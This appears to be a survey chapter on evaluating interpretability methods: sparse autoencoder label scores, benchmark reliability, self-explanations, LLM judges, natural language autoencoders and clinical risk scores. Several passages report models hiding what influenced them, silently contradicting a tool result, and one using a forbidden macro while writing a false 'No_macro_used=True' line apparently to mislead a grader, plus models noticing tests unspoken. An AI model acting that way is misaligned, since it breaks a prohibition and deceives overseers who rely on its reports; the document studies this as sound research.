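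They also ran a control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, used a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

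The labels for features in a random model can still be correct, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about saliency maps. A random network keeps information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for one word. In one random version of Pythia, one feature fired on "tasks" and another on "small". The label for the second described adjectives of size, which makes a feature for one word sound like a feature for a concept.

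Heap and colleagues found that trained models do differ from random ones in the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens, which is low when a feature fires on just one word. In trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to stay lower. The trained model also had some features, absent from the random versions, that fired on many different words and still had labels that predicted their activity well. An earlier study of chess-playing models, which Heap and colleagues cite, also found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

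Heap and colleagues found that the average label score cannot show whether autoencoders learn anything from trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing. The score was also not very sensitive to the autoencoder's quality. On a Pythia model with a billion weights, a tiny dictionary with only four active features reconstructed the vectors much less well than the standard one but had similar label scores. Label scores can still reveal some failures, since an autoencoder trained on far too little text scored badly in the later layers.

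### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained only the directions and the threshold at which each feature fires.

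They compared these versions with a fully trained autoencoder on several tests. They tested whether single features track concepts by choosing the one feature that best separated, for example, positive from negative reviews, and using it to classify new ones. They also tested whether features can change what the model does by replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says is spoken there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

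| Version | Variance explained | Classification by one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version whose directions had to stay near their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders, and that good scores on these tests do not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

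The claim in the paper's summary that baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because it is based on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did as well on all of them. Fixed random directions came close to the trained autoencoders on classification but did much worse at editing. Across two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

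A label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Training could still shape the encoder when only the directions were random or nearly random, which makes the label scores in those cases less surprising. Scores dropped when the encoder was fixed at random values, making the firing patterns themselves random, and only about 30% of features then had labels that scored above 0.7. That share is still striking, although among tens of thousands of random patterns, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

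The directions in the nearly random version are not very random either, because each can turn by 37 degrees before it reaches the limit of 0.8 similarity to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given real concept has less than one chance in 10³¹⁵ of lying within that limit of any starting direction. But a direction that started at right angles to a concept could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which may be enough to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, or 18 degrees, the classification score fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So learned directions explain part of the performance, but apparently not most of it.

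Another possible reply is that features work in groups, so tests of single features miss what training adds. When five features could contribute to the classification, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.85 and the best random version scored 0.80. Across the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, this gap was between 3% and 8%. They add that researchers usually label and edit features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features work only in groups would not support that use.

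They describe their results as criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Better tests seem possible. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones, their measures of concept matching and response to edited images both fell clearly, and the response to edits dropped almost to zero. Three existing measures did not consistently distinguish the trained autoencoders from the untrained ones. However, the untrained autoencoder had learned nothing, so it was an easier baseline to beat than one with a trained encoder.

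### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the same feature gets the same label score when researchers change details of the procedure that should not matter much. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. For each change, they calculated an intraclass correlation:

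ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

This measure is close to 1 if features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and close to 0 if differences between features are mostly noise. Values below 0.5 are treated as poor and values above 0.75 as good. The table shows the results for a small Pythia model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
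|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

For simulation and detection, the ten features with the highest scores on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A feature that scores well on one collection of texts and badly on another may be specific to one subject, but that can't explain differences between random draws. Someone who picks the best-labelled features for closer study may therefore be picking them largely at random.

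Autoencoder design had little effect by comparison. For simulation on the Pythia model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7%. When a paper reports better labels for a new design, the improvement may come from a difference in procedure.

Average scores are much steadier than scores for individual features, because errors on individual features largely cancel out. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Five runs of SAEBench's label test on the same autoencoder, with different random seeds, gave an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The comparison by Heap and colleagues uses averages, so unstable scores for individual features do not undermine it.

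Chanin calculated that two single runs of the label test must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.02, which is barely larger. For classification by one feature on SAEBench's five datasets, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035, so this test can easily miss a real advantage of a few hundredths.

Chanin also tracked the scores during training, since a good test should not show an autoencoder getting worse as it learns. Two of SAEBench's tests failed this check. In the first, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove features related to gender. The second measures whether removing features for one category, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories.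 With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, so a researcher relying on them would have preferred the untrained autoencoder. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

The remaining tests often failed to detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each with three random seeds, and compared 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The label score was not among the seven. The most reliable test of feature quality was a version of the classification test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which suggests that using more data may be one way to improve benchmarks.

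### One label for many features

A label can predict a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and a small Pythia model that experts had labeled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labeled 101 features "plural nouns", but their notes show that some of these responded to plural nouns in algebra, others responded to them in scientific writing, and some made the model more likely to produce "are" or "were".

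McCann measures the problem in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits, leaving 2.85, so a reader who knows the label still has to choose among the equivalent of about seven features.

Detection scores cannot reveal this problem because two features with the same label that fire on the same test texts get the same score. McCann suggests instead asking the second model to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. Another suggestion, which takes less compute, is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it, but this would divide the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by 101.

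The collection probably exaggerates the overlap. It covers two language models and many layers, so a researcher who knows a feature's layer has fewer candidates to consider. Many of the features also concern the same small area of grammar. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much as these careful human ones, but did not test any.

Short labels help readers, as in the experiments on written rules, but the longer label "plural nouns in algebra" gives them more information than "plural nouns". A label can also leave out what happens after a feature fires, which matters to anyone who wants to explain the model's output.

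### Agreement with human raters

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a program that tests which texts make a feature fire, then strengthens the feature and records which words the language model becomes more likely to produce. The program writes one description of what makes the feature fire, another of its effect on the model's output, and a third of how the two are connected. One feature fired on words about tourism and made the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely.

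Among 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, the two descriptions had different meanings in 70.7%. Most of these pairs had an understandable connection, as in the tourism example, but some had none. One feature fired on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A label based only on the texts that activate this feature could predict its firing perfectly without describing its effect.

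A language model scored from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the described connection, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders then rated the plausibility of the connection for 40 features without seeing these scores. The automatic pass-or-fail decision matched one researcher's judgement on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. This is strong evidence that a program can stand in for experts in judging whether such a description looks plausible, which would save them a lot of time.

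The researchers' ratings measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, however closely a program reproduces them. The program's agreement with the researchers does not show that the descriptions are correct or that the features reflect something the language model learned. It also does not validate the usual label scores, because the researchers were not rating how well a label predicts when a feature fires. Testing the same procedure on a random network would help show whether high scores require learning.

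The level of agreement may also depend on the sample, which deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, because clear successes and failures are easier to agree on than borderline cases. On the larger set of features, a second language model agreed with the first on only 80.4% of decisions of the same kind.

### Usefulness in practice

Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, since a feature can be useful without a perfect label. Korznikov and colleagues cite two unfavourable results from 2025. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and co-authors for steering a language model towards a chosen concept, even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders. A Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks and lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. Chanin cites work from the same year in which Kantamneni and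 co-authors questioned the quality of sparse autoencoders compared with methods trained directly on labelled examples.

Other results are more favourable. Van der Ben and colleagues point to early work that used features to steer models successfully. They also point to a 2025 study that used features to detect and reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly much more widely. Arad and co-authors argued in another 2025 paper that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers choose the right features.

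Liu and colleagues tested their descriptions on this selection problem, using 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench. A language model read the descriptions of both sides and judged which features were likely to steer Gemma-2-2B well. Across different numbers of features kept, steering scores were 23% better than with no selection and 31% better than with a filter based only on a feature's effect on the output. The experiment compared ways of selecting features, so it does not show whether steering with the selected features can beat the simpler methods in AxBench.

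## Studies of written explanations and those who judge them

Language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary prose. These self-explanations are hard to judge by how reasonable they look, because developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text. They are therefore likely to be convincing whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that models tend to agree with and flatter their users, so an explanation may also repeat what the reader already believes.

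Attribution methods have less of this problem. Nothing in LIME favours sensible reasons over silly ones, so it highlighted the snow that the wolf classifier was relying on. A language model that made the same mistake might have explained its answer by citing the animal's ears and muzzle.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

In an early demonstration in 2023, Turpin and co-authors added a hint favouring one answer to the prompt, and models followed it without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes two related results. Lanham and co-authors cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the models often gave the same answers. In 2025, Chen and co-authors found that models trained to reason at length also used hints without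 mentioning them.

Newer models also leave out what influenced them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report two examples from Claude Opus 4.6, made by their employer, Anthropic. In one, the model always gave an odd number when asked for a random one. After the researchers added a line of code to its instructions showing a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They note that this behaviour is brittle. In the example they print, the model answered with only a number, so it omitted the cause but did not state a false one.

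In the other example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The user would naturally have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that problems are harder to catch by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's.

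Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because a model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process. This is a good reason for doubt, but it does not rule out accurate reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment in which models could sometimes report a concept that a researcher had inserted into their internal activity. Mayne and co-authors argue, in the title of a 2026 paper, that self-explanations "help predict model behavior".

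The dispute is hard to settle partly because the usual tests of faithfulness, which delete the words an explanation cites, work badly on language models. A model may still call a review positive after a researcher removes every word that expresses an opinion. Either the explanation was wrong about what the model used, or the model fell back on other knowledge without those words. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma or running the same prompt again can change an answer. They recommend measuring this variation before judging the explanation.

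### How far people are persuaded

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 judgements from people and 13,600 from language models on how plausible the answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions were. Language models wrote arguments for or against the answers. On average, people rated an answer as more plausible after reading an argument for it and less plausible after reading an argument against it, even though most people need no help with common sense. Language models' ratings shifted in similar ways.

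Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that explanations persuade people even when the model is wrong. The study supports that claim only indirectly, because its averages cover the answers in general, and someone can rate a wrong answer as more plausible without choosing it.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, looked more directly at incorrect advice. More than 200 people made decisions with an AI's help, under ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, in which the explanations were designed to distort their trust. Most participants based their trust on the explanation itself, which is the part an attacker can rewrite most easily. But deliberately misleading explanations are a severe test, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary ones mislead people.

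Experts may be harder to mislead with a flawed explanation that looks reasonable. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. They want researchers to collect and report experts' and lay people's judgements separately, because averaging them would hide such a difference.

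### What self-explanations could be used for

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A language model could translate a technical explanation, such as an attribution, into plain language. It could also set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could give competing arguments on a contested question. The researchers suggest testing these uses by comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations, which resembles the expensive end of Kim and Doshi-Velez's scale. They have not yet run such an experiment.

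They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for the second use, because a doctor can check the cited evidence against the patient's record however the model arrived at its suggestion. Faithfulness matters more for translations, because a language model that adds or drops a cause will misrepresent the attribution. It also matters when an auditor wants to know why a system made a decision.

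### Language models as judges

Researchers often use language models to judge other models' answers, which often come with explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether an explanation can make a judge accept an answer that an image contradicts. Their judges were 14 multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

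The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. Each question came with one answer, and 96 answers were wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues then changed only the explanation attached to the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

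| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought, written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. The persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques including threats, worked no better on average than a plain justification. The more rhetorical techniques were no more effective than the others.

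Generic text with no specific content made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and a chain of thought taken from another question made them much less willing. The judges were therefore responding to more than the presence of an explanation, whereas most of the people at the library copier accepted an empty reason.

Because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability from its leniency. Let R_w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R_c the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

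discriminability: d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)

criterion: c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_c)]

A high d′ means that the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones well, and a low c means that it readily accepts both kinds. Based on the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but changes d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge, only the change in c was statistically significant, so the explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly making them better or worse at the task.

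This change barely affected overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points from 58.3%, because accepting more correct answers almost made up for accepting more wrong ones. A developer who scores a system by how many of its answers such a judge accepts could therefore raise the score just by having the system explain itself.

Cai and colleagues gave 11 of the judges blank images to test whether they had been using the images or reading only the text. Discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition, so the judges had been using the images, and the explanations swayed them anyway. Explanations also swayed the judges on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one.

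Adding a visual cue to an explanation made judges even less likely to reject wrong answers. For questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box only showed where the object was, which was not evidence for the answer. A heat map that highlights a plausible object could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test one.

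Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, though GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on the photographs. The eight openly available models had the largest drop, about 20 points on average. None of the judges were from the newest generation, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the average drop may not apply to current models.

Instructions to the judges helped somewhat. In a test with ten judges, telling them to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. But the effects were uneven, with the conservative instruction raising one model's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowering another's by 1.0.

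### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers can have one model describe another's internal activity, instead of asking the second model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a method they call a natural language autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation vector from a short English description rather than from a few features, as a sparse autoencoder does.

It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h, while the reconstructor learns to predict h from the descriptions. If h̄ is the average vector, the quality of the reconstruction is

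variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, so the two parts could score just as well by developing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each vector. They then penalised the verbalizer for departing from what it had learned. The descriptions read well largely because of these measures, so their fluency is not evidence that they are correct. The researchers also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which suggests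 that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. In a separate test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than those using other methods.

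The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

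### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the right internal state, but not that it is right about what the state does. They imagine a description in two parts. The first links the state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the state. If the second part claimed instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. They compare such a description to a witness who can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find them, but doesn't know what the suspect did.

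Reconstruction differs from tests that change the model's internal state. In 2025, Lindsey and co-authors studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had evidence that the model first represented Texas. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

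Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, which seems to count against the argument because it suggests that the score rewards truth to some degree. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score based only on closeness would produce the same pattern, since true claims are usually the closest. The steady rate of false claims supports their view. However, both patterns were noisy, and the experiment tested only claims about the text that the model had read, not the disputed claims about what the model was doing.

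Other experiments used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In the odd-number experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

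These results show that edited descriptions can predict behaviour, which reconstruction alone cannot show. But a vector meaning "even numbers are penalised" might work much as a written instruction would, whatever the original state represented. Šekrst and Geld therefore accept that the state influences the answer, but not that it is a belief about the reward. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector to a prompt that contains no reward. If odd answers became just as common, the experiment would be weak evidence for the original description. The Dallas experiment has some of the same weakness, because the researchers inserted California as well as removing Texas.

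The argument shows that the reconstruction score is not proof that an explanation is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important conclusions in other ways, and the argument is less damaging to that use. In the case of the rigged tool, for example, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method for tracing the influence of internal features supported this account. Still, a few successful case studies cannot show how often such hypotheses are wrong.

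Independent checks are hardest to find for the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect, which is a model suspecting that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for this suspicion. Descriptions that mentioned it were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld note that a state that only registers a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, so it may have picked up the topic instead of a suspicion.

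Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes internal activity as encoding "Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will read the descriptions as testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence. They want developers to separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, and to publish the rate of false claims. They would also require an explanatory claim to pass a test like the Dallas one before it is used in an audit.

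Anthropic's more recent position is cautious. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need for tools that monitor internal activity directly, but does not yet consider these translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is compatible with most of Šekrst and Geld's argument. A monitor can usefully flag a suspicious conversation even if its explanation is sometimes wrong, as long as someone investigates. The greater risk is treating a conversation as safe because the monitor found nothing.

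### What a reader can check

Readers can still catch errors in the parts of an explanation that they can check against something else. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone who reads the whole script can see that the line is false, but not why the model wrote it. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader.

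Readers can also look for contradictions within an explanation or between the explanation and the answer. If two steps contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and readers can discover this without access to the model. The experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that readers should form their own answer before reading the explanation, and that anyone measuring their performance should report separately how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones.

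An explanation can contain a factual error and still be faithful. Suppose a model recommends penicillin and gives as one reason that the patient has no allergies, although the record lists an allergy. The model may have relied on that mistake, in which case the explanation shows the doctor what to correct.

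## Evidence from professional use

Answering Kim and Doshi-Velez's question about saving patients requires studies of professionals at work, not just the experiments with the public. A strong case for sparsity comes from neurology, where doctors use a six-item score to decide how long to monitor a patient for seizures.

### Scoring a patient's seizure risk

Many seizures in hospital patients cause no obvious movement, so doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and hospitals have few machines. The 2HELPS2B score, whose name is a reminder of its items, estimates a patient's risk of seizures from five EEG features and one fact about the patient's history.

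| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 cycles per second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves (epileptiform discharges) | 1 |
| Any of three repeating patterns, including LPDs, which are discharges that recur on one side of the brain | 1 |
| "Plus" features, meaning extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of one of those three patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
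| BIRDs, which are brief rhythmic bursts that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

A doctor can work out the score, the risk and the recommendation without a computer. For example, if a patient with a brain haemorrhage has recently had a twitching arm and the first hour of EEG contains LPDs, the twitching and the LPDs each add one point. The total of 2 gives a predicted seizure risk of 27% and a recommendation of at least 24 hours of monitoring. Without the twitching, the score would be 1, the risk 12% and the recommendation 12 hours. With the twitching and discharges faster than twice a second, the score would be 3 and the risk 50%.

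*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 patients whose data had not been used to develop it. The table compares the score's predictions with the share of patients who had seizures.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | below 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
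| Observed in the new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The typical gap between predicted and observed seizure risk was 4.0 percentage points, within the limit of 5 that the researchers had set for clinical use. The area under the curve was 0.80, so a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure would score higher than one who did not about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Patients who had no seizure in the first hour and scored 0 for that hour had a 3.1% risk of seizure over the next three days.

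The study covered only patients whose doctors had already ordered an EEG, and excluded those monitored after a cardiac arrest. The points are easy to add up, but the score depends on a specialist recognising patterns such as LPDs, which few people can tell from other activity on an EEG.

### How the score affects monitoring

An accurate score may not change what doctors do. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score and its recommendation to EEG reports at three hospital campuses in Texas. They compared patients with scores of 2 or less before and after the change.

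| Score | Average monitoring before | Average monitoring after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction in monitoring time, short of their 30% target. That figure matches a comparison of December, when monitoring times were longest before the change, with February, when they were shortest after it. Comparing the averages for all months before and after the change gives a reduction of about 16%. Patients with a score of 0 were still monitored for over 16 hours, although their score indicated that they needed only one.

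None of the 101 patients in the later group had a seizure. This is reassuring, but the risks that Struck and colleagues found imply roughly 15 seizures in such a group. These patients may have been at lower risk, or the specialists may have given higher scores to patients whose seizures they had already seen.

Many of the low-risk patients who were monitored for more than 24 hours had suffered a cardiac arrest. Valaparla and colleagues suspect that the patients' doctors wanted the EEG to help judge the chance of recovery, which 2HELPS2B does not estimate. If so, it was reasonable for the doctors to ignore the recommendation.

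At the University of North Carolina, doctors introduced the score along with daily conversations between the intensive-care doctor and the specialist reading the EEG. According to *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, which covers 235 patients, monitoring time then fell in every risk group, and the drop was significant in the lowest-risk group. A clinician there told VJNeurology that the team could take the machine off a patient who scored zero and use it for someone else. But the conversations alone might have shortened monitoring, and neither hospital system assigned patients at random.

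### Rudin's case for sparse models

Struck and co-workers built 2HELPS2B with RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, which *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes. RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points that make the following sum as small as possible:

average of ln(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with non-zero points)

Here sᵢ is the total for patient i, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first term penalises bad predictions, and C₀ sets how much an extra item must improve the predictions to be included. The user can also cap the number of items.

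Rounding an ordinary model's weights is simpler but can ruin the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model with weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many more small ones. Rounding changes the first two to 5 and 6 and the rest to zero, although the small weights together may matter a great deal.

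The points in 2HELPS2B are the model itself, so they need no separate test of faithfulness. This is the core of the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A second model that explained a complicated one perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A second model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

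An approximation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data. An approximation that uses race could therefore reproduce many of a model's predictions even if the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a formula containing race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

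Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to represent a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true without reproducing the model. For example, Sun and colleagues found that a larger loan alone would make an otherwise typical borrower high-risk. Such a statement is incomplete, but it may be enough for a loan applicant.

A sparse model is useful only if it predicts well, and Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which can require more than 130 entries. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved predictions much more than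 changing the algorithm did.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For six entries it is about 6%.

Rudin treats sparsity as a measure of quality for some uses but not others. A doctor or judge who has to memorise a model needs a short one, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand. For images, Rudin, Chen and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples. For loans, they suggest feeding several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults, into a larger one. The combined model has more parts than a single short list, but it groups them in a way that a loan officer may find natural.

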